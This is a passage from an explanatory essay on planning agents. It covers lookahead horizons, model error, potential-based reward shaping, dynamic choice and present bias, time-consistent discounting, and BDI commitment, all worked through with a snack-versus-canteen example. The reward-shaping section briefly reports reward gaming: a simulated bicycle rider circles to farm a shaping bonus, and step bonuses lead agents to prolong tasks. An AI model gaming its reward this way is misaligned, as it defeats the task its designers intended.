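This is a fair description of the moment of choice, but what the agent has learned already reflects later consequences. Its score of 8 for walking away from the snack includes the penalties for both walks and the reward for the meal. Depending only on the current state isn't a defect in an MDP either, because the state contains all the information the best possible policy needs. A designer can also compute a policy by working backwards through a model, which is reasoning about future actions done in advance.

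In 2015 Liu and Schubert made a better argument, that learned policies are specific to one domain and do not scale to worlds with many different objects and situations, whereas deliberation is general. Suppose there are 20 stalls along the road and each may be open or closed. Each position on the road then has more than a million possible states, and a policy stored as a table needs an entry for every one. A planner needs the 20 facts and one description of what buying food does. Modern learned policies are networks that generalise from the situations they were trained on, so they don't need a separate entry for each state, but whether they generalise correctly to a new combination has to be tested.

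The psychologist Amitai Shenhav made a similar objection, according to *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), SensorimotorAI's account of a discussion with him. He argued that a pure policy assumes every combination of environment and goal has been compiled in advance. He thought this might work in Atari games but doubted it could handle ordinary life, where even brushing one's teeth involves interruptions and competing goals. He argued from plausibility, and the account reports no experiment.

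Search makes a clear difference when something changes. If an agent that searches three steps ahead finds out at home that the canteen now serves only a meal worth 4, it calculates that the trip is now worth 2 and eats the snack that day.

An agent that looks one step ahead and relies on stored values takes longer, even if it fully replaces a state's stored value each time it leaves that state. On the first trip it still expects 9 at the halfway point, and it finds out only at the canteen that the meal is worth 4. On the second trip it passes through the halfway point again and lowers that value to −1 + 4 = 3. On the third day it compares −1 + 3 = 2 with the snack and stays at home. The correction moves back one state per trip, so the agent wastes two trips here and would waste more on a longer road.

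Search also helps when the stored values are only rough. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a planner that adds up the rewards over a few steps, then adds a learned estimate of the long-term value at the end to prevent short-sighted plans. In one simulated navigation task, planning five steps ahead earned substantially more reward than planning one step ahead and triggered the safety mechanism less often. Planning nine steps ahead eventually did no better than planning five. A few steps of search had apparently corrected most of the estimate's important errors.

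### What a limited horizon can cost

Most planning agents don't know the true values of states and have to stop searching at some point. *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2022) considers an agent that looks H steps ahead and replans after every action. Its loss relative to perfect behaviour shrinks in proportion to γᴴ times the largest error in the values it assumes at the end of the lookahead, where γ is the discount factor. More accurate estimates of those values can therefore make up for a shorter search.

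If the agent assumes nothing about what comes after its horizon, as ME did, it can use a simpler formula. *Rolling Horizon Policies in Multistage Stochastic Programming* (2021) gives it in terms of costs. For rewards between 0 and κ per step, the corresponding bound for a horizon of τ steps is

loss ≤ γ^τ · κ / (1 − γ).

The second factor, κ/(1 − γ), is the most any agent could collect, which it would do by earning κ at every step forever. With rewards of up to 10 per step, the bound gives these figures.

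| Discount factor γ | Largest possible total | Largest loss with a horizon of 3 | Horizon that keeps the loss to 1% of the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 72.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 970.3 | 459 |

For a patient agent, these horizons are too long to search exhaustively. With four choices at each step, 44 steps give about 3 × 10²⁶ sequences. The bound also does not apply to an agent like ME that does not discount, because its total reward may be infinite.

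The bound covers the worst case, in which the largest rewards lie just outside the agent's horizon wherever it goes, but ordinary problems are usually less extreme. *How long is long enough?* (2024), which deals with scheduling energy storage, calls a horizon a forecast horizon if the decisions it produces now would remain optimal whatever prices came afterwards. Any longer horizon is then a forecast horizon too. In the snack example with γ = 1, three actions are a forecast horizon if the agent has the same prospects after the meal as after the snack.

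Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify some of the features of an MDP that limit the loss from planning with a short horizon, even when the model is accurate. Some depend only on the rewards, and others only on how actions move the agent between states.

### When looking further makes things worse

*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) distinguishes the horizon beyond which more correct information about the future adds no profit from the horizon that is best when forecasts are uncertain. Planning past the first horizon is merely redundant when information is perfect, but it can do harm when the model is faulty.

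Suppose the agent has visited the canteen once, on a day when the meal was worth 10, though it is usually worth 2. The foresighted agent expects 10, makes the trip and typically ends with −1 − 1 + 2 = 0. The agent with a horizon of two has the same error in its model but doesn't plan far enough ahead to use it, so it eats the snack and ends with 3.

As the horizon grows, errors in the model are more likely to mislead the planner, for two reasons. First, errors accumulate along a sequence. If a model predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets five steps right 59% of the time and twenty steps right 12% of the time. Second, there are more sequences to choose from, and because the planner picks whichever looks best, it tends to choose one that the model overrates.

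Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out this trade-off for a model that the agent estimates from data. They distinguish the discount factor by which a designer judges the agent's behaviour, γ_eval, from the discount factor γ with which the agent plans. A lower γ means a shorter planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the agent knows the rewards and has seen n samples of each action in each state, then with probability at least 1 − δ its loss is at most

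(γ_eval − γ)R_max / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] · √[ ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n ].

R_max is the largest reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for these rewards and this γ under at least one set of transition probabilities. The first term accounts for the loss from short-sightedness, and it falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second term accounts for the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ. The factor 2/(1 − γ)² in the second term is 8 at γ = 0.5, 200 at 0.9 and 20,000 at 0.99. More data reduce only the second term, so the best γ rises as the agent gathers data.

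Patient planning resembles overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the accidents of a small sample, because a patient planner chooses among more candidate policies (a larger |Π|) with the same evidence. At γ = 0, only the greedy policy can be optimal (if there are no ties), so bad data about transitions cannot mislead the agent. As γ approaches 1, at least |A| to the power |S| − 2 policies can be optimal. In a world with ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

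The formula is too loose to be useful for setting the horizon. With γ_eval = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, no agent can lose more than 100, and the first term alone is 90 at γ = 0.9. The simulations are better evidence for the effect. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds of ten states and two actions, and for each one drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short random runs. They judged every agent with γ_eval = 0.99. The best planning discount factor, averaged over worlds, was between roughly 0.4 and 0.65 and increased with the amount of data. Agents that planned with 0.99 lost more than agents that gave future rewards much less weight.

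The same pattern appeared in RockSample, a standard test problem with a huge number of states, using a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Here the model was accurate, but the agent could sample only some of the possible futures. A medium search depth always did best, and searching deeper than that without more samples made the planner worse. The best depth increased as the number of samples went from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

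Recent planners with learned models show a similar limit. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon of trained agents and found that longer planning was "not uniformly better". The useful range was roughly 3 to 12 steps. Its planner normally looks six steps ahead and replans from a real observation after every action, so it never needs accurate predictions twenty steps ahead. Liu and Schubert chose three to five steps for ME to save computing time, but a short horizon might also have improved ME's choices in a world it modeled less accurately.

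The best planning horizon can differ from state to state. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), the agent learns how quickly its model's errors build up around each state and sets its horizon there accordingly. These agents learned good behaviour from less experience than agents without this adjustment. An agent that sets out on a trip with unrewarding first steps from one place and refuses a similar trip from another may therefore be planning sensibly in both.

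### How often a short lookahead is enough

In an MDP with T steps and A actions where only one exact sequence earns a reward, a learner may have to try nearly all Aᵀ sequences. If such worst cases were typical, learning by trial and error would be close to impossible. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) examined how real test problems compare with the worst case. They collected 155 deterministic environments (67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds) and listed every state of each, in some cases tens of millions, so that they could calculate exact values.

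An agent can evaluate an action by assuming that it will act completely at random afterward. In about two-thirds of the environments studied, always choosing the action with the highest value under that assumption was optimal.

In the snack example, suppose that at the halfway point the agent can either go on to the canteen, for 9 in total, or give up, for 0. An agent choosing at random there gets 4.5 on average, so setting out from home is worth −1 + 4.5 = 3.5. That is just enough to beat the snack, even though the calculation assumes that the agent will give up half the time. With two ways of giving up, the average would fall to 3 and setting out would be worth only 2. The agent would have to search two steps exactly before assuming random behaviour, and would then find that setting out is worth −1 + 9 = 8.

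The effective horizon generalises this. Suppose an agent searches all sequences of k actions and judges each end point by the average total reward of m random continuations. The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which this method finds the best policy at least half the time, where A is the number of available actions. The logarithm converts the sampling into an equivalent number of search steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. The worst-case estimate for that game is about 10²⁵ steps of experience, but two common learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, each solved it in fewer than 1.5 million.

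PPO found the optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where it was optimal to choose the action with the highest value under a random policy, and in 15 of the 51 where it was not. Estimates based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.69 for estimates that ignored every reward beyond a fixed window.

The random continuations run to the end of the game, so they include rewards far beyond the k steps the agent searches. Laidlaw and colleagues show that moving all the rewards in a simple example to the very end leaves its effective horizon almost unchanged. An agent like ME, which ignores everything after its last step, would have to search all the way to the end to find those rewards. These results show that a crude guess about what follows is often good enough, but they give little support to planners that stop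 after three actions.

The environments are also mostly games, designed so that people can learn them, and all are deterministic. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the approach to environments with chance. Neither result shows what a trained network computes when it acts. A network that takes an unrewarded step may have learned to do so from experience in which even random actions afterwards often led to a reward.

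### Rewards placed on intermediate steps

Adding rewards along the way, known as reward shaping, can also help a short-sighted or inexperienced agent, but it can go badly wrong. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider to reach a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

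In the snack example, the bonus of 5 for each walk towards the canteen has the same fault if the agent can turn round. Walking out earns −1 + 5 = 4 and walking back costs 1, so each round trip earns 3 and the agent has no reason ever to eat. The obvious fix is to take the bonus away when the agent walks back.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a general version of this repair works. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each transition from s to s′ the reward

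F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Their theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added rewards is also optimal without them, and the other way round. The proof takes a few lines. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In an endless run with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to nothing. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same whatever the agent does. Adding the same number to the total of every policy cannot change which one is best.

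*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse. An added reward on transitions must have this form to preserve the best policies in every possible world, apart from rescaling the original rewards. Another kind of bonus may be harmless in a particular world, but the designer has to check.

In the snack example with γ = 1, suppose the designer uses the true values as potentials, which are 8 for home, 9 for the halfway point, 10 for the canteen and 0 once the agent has eaten.

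| Action | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk from home to the halfway point | −1 | 9 − 8 = 1 | 0 |
| Walk on to the canteen | −1 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 |
| Eat the meal | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Eat the snack | 3 | 0 − 8 = −8 | −5 |

The trip is still 5 points better than the snack, but now a greedy agent also sets out, because the first step of the trip earns 0 and the snack earns −5. The designer has moved the meal's value forward to the first step without changing which choice is better. Designers would have to solve the problem first to find perfect potentials, so in practice they use a rough estimate. In a grid world where moves succeed 80% of the time and each attempt earns −1, Ng, Harada and Russell estimated the potential as the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

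The potential assigned to a final state can change the agent's choice. If the designer gave the state after the snack a potential of 8 instead of 0, the snack would bring 3 + 8 − 8 = 3 and the whole trip 8 − 8 = 0, so the agent would stay at home. Setting the potential to zero in every final state avoids this. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes later work that extends the guarantee to runs of fixed length and to more complicated bonuses. It also mentions that an earlier method for converting bonuses into potential form turned out not to be safe, because it can change the best policy.

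Designers still use bonuses that the theorem does not cover. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that bonuses given at every step can make an agent prolong a task or put off finishing it. Giving a bonus only once prevents endless collecting but can still change the agent's choice. If the meal were worth 4, the trip would be worth 2 and the snack would be better. A single bonus of 2 at the halfway point would raise the trip's value to 4, and the agent would choose it over the better snack. The 50 points that Liu and Schubert's single-minded agent expected from each cooking lesson were not of the potential form either, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's route to the pasta was the best one.

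Shaping is closely related to the stored values that let an agent act far-sightedly without searching. Over a lookahead of h steps, potential-based rewards add γʰΦ(s_h) − Φ(s₀) to every plan's return, so the planner makes the same choice as it would with no extra rewards and Φ as its estimate of value at the end of the search. Wiewiora proved a similar result for learning agents in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. A learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. For a broad class of learners, the two behave indistinguishably. The initial estimates still affect how fast they learn, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a constant to the potentials can make shaping more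 effective.

An observer therefore can't always tell a designer's bonus from a learned expectation, even by changing the world and watching the agent. If the canteen stops serving meals, an agent that gets a flat bonus for each walk keeps going, but a learner with the potential-based rewards in the table gets −10 for the wasted trip and −5 for the snack. After enough trips, the learner stays at home, just as an agent with an outdated habit would.

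## Arguments about plans the agent may not finish

The Bellman equation values a state on the assumption that the agent will take the best action at every later step. In the snack example, the trip to the canteen is worth 8 because after the first walk the agent walks again and eats a meal. If the agent is going to give up at the halfway point, setting out is worth −1 and it should eat the snack. An agent that replans after every action can't assume it will finish its plan, because it decides on each step again when it gets there and may decide differently even if nothing in the world has changed.

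Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines it as a case where a series of choices does not serve a person's concerns well, even though each choice seems to.

### Professor Procrastinate

The standard case in moral philosophy is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in an influential 1986 article. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the professor has to decide whether to agree to review a student's paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student finds a less helpful reader and gets a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't write it, the student gets no offer. She is able to write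 the review, but if she agrees, she won't write it.

Actualists judge an act by what the agent would do next, so they hold that she ought to decline. Possibilists judge it by the best the agent could do next, so they hold that she ought to agree. Both sides can accept that she is able to write the review but won't.

*Probabilism*, a 2023 article on the debate, assigns three values in a parallel medical case: 10 for the best course, 0 for declining and −10 for starting without finishing. An actualist therefore values agreeing at −10, while a possibilist values it at 10. A planning agent faces the same choice when it values a state, because it can assume either the policy it will actually follow from there or the best policy available. ME's lookahead was possibilist because it assumed that ME would carry out the best sequence it had found.

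The main objection to possibilism is that it can require a step that leads to the worst outcome, however bad. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline if she won't write it. Actualists also point out that a friend who knew her habits would advise her to decline. Fred Feldman answered that good advice need not be true. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on him turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

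Christopher Woodard's 2009 example is closer to the case of a reward-seeking agent because it involves only self-interest. Smith would benefit from a flight, but she is afraid of flying and would not board the plane if she bought a ticket. It is hard to believe that she should buy the ticket anyway. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that boarding is under her control and that this is what matters.

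Possibilists object in turn that actualism lets people escape obligations by having bad characters. On the actualist view, the professor has no duty to help the student in the best way, simply because she is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case, in which a murderer will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. Standard actualists must conclude that he ought to kill one, although he could avoid killing anyone, now or later.

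Jackson and Pargetter tried to keep part of both views. They held that the professor ought to decline when the options are agreeing and declining, but ought to agree and write when the options are whole courses of action. She can't do both, but they argued that she can still do everything she ought, because if she did agree and write the review, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write it, and she would no longer be obliged to decline. Their view requires giving up the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them.

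The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this answer fails if the professor is very unlikely to write the review but not certain not to. Even if she does write it, she was very unlikely to when she agreed, so the reason to decline remains.

*Probabilism* (2023) starts from the claim that there are no facts yet about what a free agent will do, only probabilities. On a simple expected-value reading, agreeing is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), where p is the probability that the professor follows through, so she should agree if p is above one half. If failure were worth −100 instead of −10, p would have to be above about 0.91. If success were worth 100 and failure −10, p would only have to be above about 0.09. This may explain why people's intuitions shift between the two views as the stakes change.

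Another group, the securitists, thinks the professor's choice should depend on whether anything she could intend now would lead her to write the review later. If a firm decision today would be enough, she should make it and agree. If she would not write it whatever she decided today, she should decline.

For a reward-seeking agent, the actualists have the stronger argument. The possibilists' strongest objection is that actualism lets an agent escape a duty, but an agent that only wants a high total has no duty to escape. It should forecast its own behaviour the same way it forecasts whether the canteen will be open. The possibilist value of 10 is still useful to the agent, because the difference between that and the 0 it gets by declining indicates how much it would gain by making itself reliable.

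### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz analysed people whose plans change over time. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). One small project can show how the kinds of chooser differ.

Suppose an agent counts today's costs and gains in full but halves everything later. The project costs 1 today and 5 tomorrow, and brings 9 the day after. Today, the agent values it at

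−1 + (−5 + 9)/2 = 1,

so starting looks worthwhile. Tomorrow, the agent will value continuing at

−5 + 9/2 = −0.5,

so stopping will look better.

| Chooser | What it expects of itself tomorrow | What it does | Total, counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | To finish | Starts, then quits | −1 |
| Sophisticated | To quit | Never starts | 0 |
| Resolute | To finish, because it has decided to | Finishes | −1 − 5 + 9 = 3 |

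The sophisticated agent does what an actualist would recommend. The naive agent takes the step a possibilist would recommend, but only because it wrongly expects to finish the plan.

The sophisticated agent and the greedy agent both refuse a first step with a reward of −1. An observer could tell them apart by offering a contract under which the agent loses another 1 if it quits tomorrow. Continuing at −0.5 would then be better than quitting at −1, so the sophisticated agent signs, starts and finishes with 3. The greedy agent still refuses to start, and the naive agent sees no need for the contract. An agent that refuses an unrewarding step may therefore have looked further ahead than one that takes it.

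The difficulty with resolute choice is that on the second day the agent must act on a preference it no longer has, since it values continuing at −0.5 and stopping at 0. The practical defence is that agents who can do this end up better off and don't need to pay anyone to hold them to their plans. In this example, the first-day agent also prefers finishing to never starting, by 1 to 0, and only the second-day agent objects. The defence is convincing if the second-day view is a passing bias, but much weaker if the agent has learned something. If the final gain had dropped from 9 to 4, finishing would lose 1 from the second day onwards even when counted in full, and a sensible resolute agent would stop.

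### Present bias in longer tasks

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) extends the comparison between naive and sophisticated agents to tasks of any structure. It represents a task as a graph, a set of points joined by one-way links, with a cost on each link. The agent has to get from the start to the finish. At each point it multiplies the cost of the next link by a bias b, which is greater than 1, and counts later costs at their true size. Giving future costs half the weight of immediate ones is equivalent to a bias of 2.

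Two ten-day tasks illustrate their main results. In the first, an agent with a bias of 2 has to do a chore once. The chore costs 1 on the first day and 50% more each day after that. In the second, the agent can collect one prize, whose value starts at 1 on the first day and also grows by 50% a day.

| Agent | Cost of the chore | Value of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1 (day 1) | 38.4 (day 10) |
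| Naive | 38.4 (day 10) | 25.6 (day 9) |
| Sophisticated | 1.5 (day 2) | 1 (day 1) |

The naive agent puts the chore off every day, because twice today's cost is always more than tomorrow's. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the deadline. It knows that on day 9 it would wait until day 10, so on day 8 it would do the chore rather than face the day-10 cost. The same reasoning leads it to act on day 6, 4 or 2 if the chore is still undone, so on day 1 it waits only one day.

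With the prize, this kind of reasoning leaves the sophisticated agent worse off. It knows it would grab the prize on day 9, which makes waiting on day 8 less attractive, so it would grab it on day 8, and so on back to day 1. The naive agent waits until day 9 because it wrongly believes that it will hold out until the end.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a sophisticated agent's cost is at most b times the lowest possible cost on any graph, whereas a naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. When the aim is to collect rewards, the naive agent has the better guarantee. It always gets at least 1/b of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small fraction of it.

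An agent can also be partly wrong about its bias. If it overestimates the bias as b′, its cost is at most b′ times the lowest possible, but if it underestimates the bias, it can do as badly as a fully naive agent.

When the only reward is at the finish and the agent may stop on the way, naive agents sometimes start and then give up, but sophisticated agents never do. A larger final reward can stop a sophisticated agent from starting, because its later self may then accept a route it would otherwise refuse, and its earlier self may consider that route not worth taking.

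### Postponement without present bias

An agent can also fail to finish when it counts every reward inside its horizon in full, as ME did. Suppose that each step offers a snack worth 1. The agent can instead start a job that takes two uninterrupted steps, worth 0 and then 5, after which it can earn nothing more. The agent looks three steps ahead and replans after every step. Starting the job now earns 5 and taking a snack first earns 6, so the agent takes the snack. The totals are the same at the next step, so it takes another.

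If the world ends after ten steps and the agent did not expect it, the agent has earned 10. An agent that knew step ten was the last would have earned 13 by taking eight snacks and then doing the job, because with two steps left the job brings 5 and two snacks bring 2.

A longer moving horizon doesn't help, since one more snack before the job always adds 1. Commitment makes things worse here, because an agent that carries out its whole first plan takes one snack, does the job and ends with 6.

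*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example of an agent that postpones its reward forever. The agent can collect one reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the step after that, and so on. With a horizon of two steps, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it gets nothing. Commitment does help here, because an agent that sticks to its first plan gets 2/3. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.9 waits two steps and takes 3/4.

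An agent that never starts the job still finds the reward at the end of it in every search, although an observer might conclude that the agent can't see the reward. Lattimore and Hutter add that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth and that this seldom seems to cause serious trouble of this kind, presumably because few games have rewards arranged like this.

### Which discounting keeps an agent consistent

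Lattimore and Hutter also worked out exactly which ways of weighting future rewards avoid these reversals. Write w(k, t) for the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They proved that the agent keeps to its plans in every possible environment if and only if

w(k, t) = α_k · w(1, t) for every t from k onwards,

where α_k is a constant for each time k. At each later time, in other words, the agent may rescale its original weights but may not change their proportions. (The result concerns preferences only, so an agent that learns something new may still change its plan.)

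In many models, the weight depends only on the length of the delay. The only consistent scheme is then geometric discounting, in which each extra step of delay multiplies the reward by the same γ. Strotz had already shown this for continuous time. Each passing day brings every reward one day closer, so their relative weights stay the same only if each day of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. The halving agent does not discount this way. On the first day it gives the cost of 5 and the gain of 9 equal weights, but on the second day it gives the cost twice the weight of the gain.

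A geometric agent would never start the project and then quit. It values starting at −1 + γ(−5 + 9γ), which can be positive only if −5 + 9γ, the value of continuing on the second day, is also positive.

Hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe people, divides a reward by (1 + κ × delay). If κ is above 0.1 per day, an agent that discounts this way prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Many people express both preferences.

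A moving horizon is also inconsistent, because a reward just beyond it has weight 0 now and weight 1 at the next step. A fixed lifetime is consistent, which is why the agent that knew about step ten earned the full 13. Any other set of weights also becomes consistent if the agent fixes it at the start and keeps it. If the halving agent kept its first-day weights, it would value continuing on the second day at (−5 + 9)/2 = 2 and would finish. For a programmed agent, resolute choice may require only remembering the original weights.

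Small departures from consistency do limited harm. Lattimore and Hutter proved a bound on the loss that depends on how much the discount weights change from one step to the next. Cutting off geometric discounting far in the future therefore causes little loss, because the weights there are already tiny. ME did not discount at all, so this result does not show that its loss would be small.

Some evidence suggests that consistency also matters for trained agents. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) compared two learning agents that both knew the current time step, only one of which used time-consistent weights. The consistent agent did better in 33 of 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game. It also beat a standard agent with geometric discounting in 40 of the 50, but that agent did not know the time step, so the two differed in more than their discounting.

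### Pollock's case for judging whole plans

*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* concludes that people can have reasons only for single acts, because nobody can perform a whole sequence at once. In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock argues instead that plans are the proper objects of rational choice and that an action is rational because it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

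His example is an agent that has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. If each delivery is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and overloading the truck does expected damage of 6, then taking either metal alone is worth 9 and taking both together is worth 13. An agent that compares single actions overloads the truck, although two separate trips would be worth 18.

This is a good objection to valuing actions in isolation, but it doesn't apply to an agent that looks ahead. Such an agent values the gold trip at 18, which is 9 for the trip itself plus the 9 still available afterwards.

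Pollock then argues that an agent can't simply choose the best plan either. Suppose an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices, and delivering to office 1 takes fewer resources. "Deliver to office 2, then recharge the battery" is still worth more than "deliver to office 1", but less than "deliver to office 1, then recharge". The robot can nearly always improve a plan by adding another useful errand, so no limited plan is the best, and a robot that adopted only unbeatable plans would have nothing to do.

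His alternative is locally global planning. The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted and not yet carried out. It makes a change C to the master plan M whenever

EV(M with C) > EV(M),

where EV is the expected value. A change can add several plans and delete others, as when a robot truck finds a cheaper filling station and drops its earlier plan to refuel. Pollock suggests that the agent should assume that the values of separate plans add up unless it finds that they interfere with each other.

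The rule handles the trip to the canteen well. Adding the first walk alone would lower the plan's value by 1, but replacing the snack with the whole trip raises it from 3 to 8. When the agent notices the drink, adding it raises the value by another 2, and the agent doesn't need to reconsider the rest of its plan for the day.

### Whether a policy already covers every later choice

The standard reply is that a policy makes all this unnecessary, because it gives an action for every state the agent might reach. It therefore can't be extended with another errand, and the best policy is well defined. Pollock discusses such policies as "universal plans" and answers that no realistic agent could find one. With only 300 yes-or-no features, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, situations to cover. The designer could solve a smaller problem instead, but its best policy may not be part of the best policy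 for the larger one.

The number rules out a table with a separate entry for each situation, but it doesn't rule out shorter policies, as one of Pollock's own examples shows. An agent has 300 chances to press buttons, each of which can remove one of 300 blocks from a table. A removed block pays $100 and a press costs $2. Half the blocks are greasy, and for those a press works only one time in ten. The first press of a button is worth $53 on average, and a second press of the same button, without checking whether the first worked, is worth only $2.50. People quickly see that they should press each button once. Pollock calculates that a full policy would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge, but "press each button once" can be stated in a few words.

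Pollock's argument is stronger as a point about computation than as a proof that no plan is optimal. Ordinary finite problems have a best policy if the rewards, the possible actions and the agent's lifetime are given, but a real agent usually can't find it and has to improve whatever plan it has.

The reply has another weakness. A policy specifies an action for every later state, but an agent that replans will take those actions only if it reaches the same conclusions again. A geometric agent with an exact model will do so. The halving agent and the agent that keeps putting off its job won't, so the best policy as calculated at the start is a poor forecast of what they will do.

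Pollock's rule doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose the agent with the snacks and the job has adopted a plan to do the job now, which is worth 5. Taking a snack first raises the value to 6, so the rule allows the change. After the snack, the remaining plan is worth 5 again, and another snack would improve it. If the agent keeps making these improvements, it never does the job. It also needs to know when its time will run out, or to have some other reason to stop improving the plan and carry it out.

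## Simulations of when to leave a plan for a new opportunity

Planning takes time, which is one reason to stop improving a plan and carry it out. This is central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. People have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate their current actions with their later ones and with other people's. Settled intentions spare them from deliberating again and make coordination easier. Someone who has decided to travel by train tomorrow can look for a hotel near the station without comparing the train with the car again.

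Bratman therefore holds that a rational agent resists reconsidering its intentions. This resistance is often a habit and involves no decision, as when the traveller doesn't think about the car. He judges such habits by their consequences, so a failure to reconsider can be rational if it comes from a good habit, even when reconsidering would have led to a better result on that occasion. He restricts the argument to avoid "rule-worship", following a useful rule even where breaking it would clearly be better. He finds no such restriction in McClennen's defence of resolute choice.

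### Putting a price on planning

Classical decision theory does not account for the time and computing power spent on making a decision. Schut and Wooldridge write in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* that it seems to require unlimited amounts of both. Their example is MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to identify an infection, MYCIN could not decide any sooner, but a doctor often has to act on the first signs of bacterial growth.

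In the snack-and-meal example, planning did not reduce an agent's reward. Here, each round of planning subtracts from it. The table gives the resulting total rewards for three agents that all set out for the canteen. The first replans before every action, so it plans four times on a day with the drink and three times on a day without it. The second plans once at home and keeps to that plan. The third plans at home and replans only if it sees something new.

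| Agent | Cost 0.5, drink there | Cost 0.5, no drink | Cost 1, drink there | Cost 1, no drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replans before every action | 8 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Keeps to its first plan | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Replans only on seeing something new | 9 | 7.5 | 8 | 7 |

With a planning penalty of 0.5, the agent that always replans scores 0.5 more than the committed agent when the drink is there and 1 less when it isn't, so it does better on average only if the drink is there on more than two days in three. With a penalty of 1, it does worse every day. The third agent never scores below the other two, but only because in this example it can notice the drink without a penalty and tell at once that the drink is worth planning for.

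### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Computer scientists turned Bratman's account into the belief-desire-intention model, or BDI. In each cycle, a BDI agent observes the world, updates its beliefs and decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it reconsiders, it lists its options, chooses its intentions again and makes a new plan if the old one no longer suits them. Either way, it then carries out the next action.

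Rao and Georgeff define three strategies for keeping an intention. The last two columns show how they apply to an agent on its way to the canteen.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until it believes it has succeeded, or until | It learns the canteen has closed for good | It no longer wants the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | (no other condition) | Walks on | Walks on |
| Single-minded | it no longer believes success is possible | Gives up | Walks on |
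| Open-minded | the intention is no longer one of its goals | Gives up | Gives up |

The open-minded agent gives up when the canteen closes because, in this model, an agent can only have goals it believes it can achieve. Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixture, in which an agent can change its ends but does not reconsider the means once it has chosen them.

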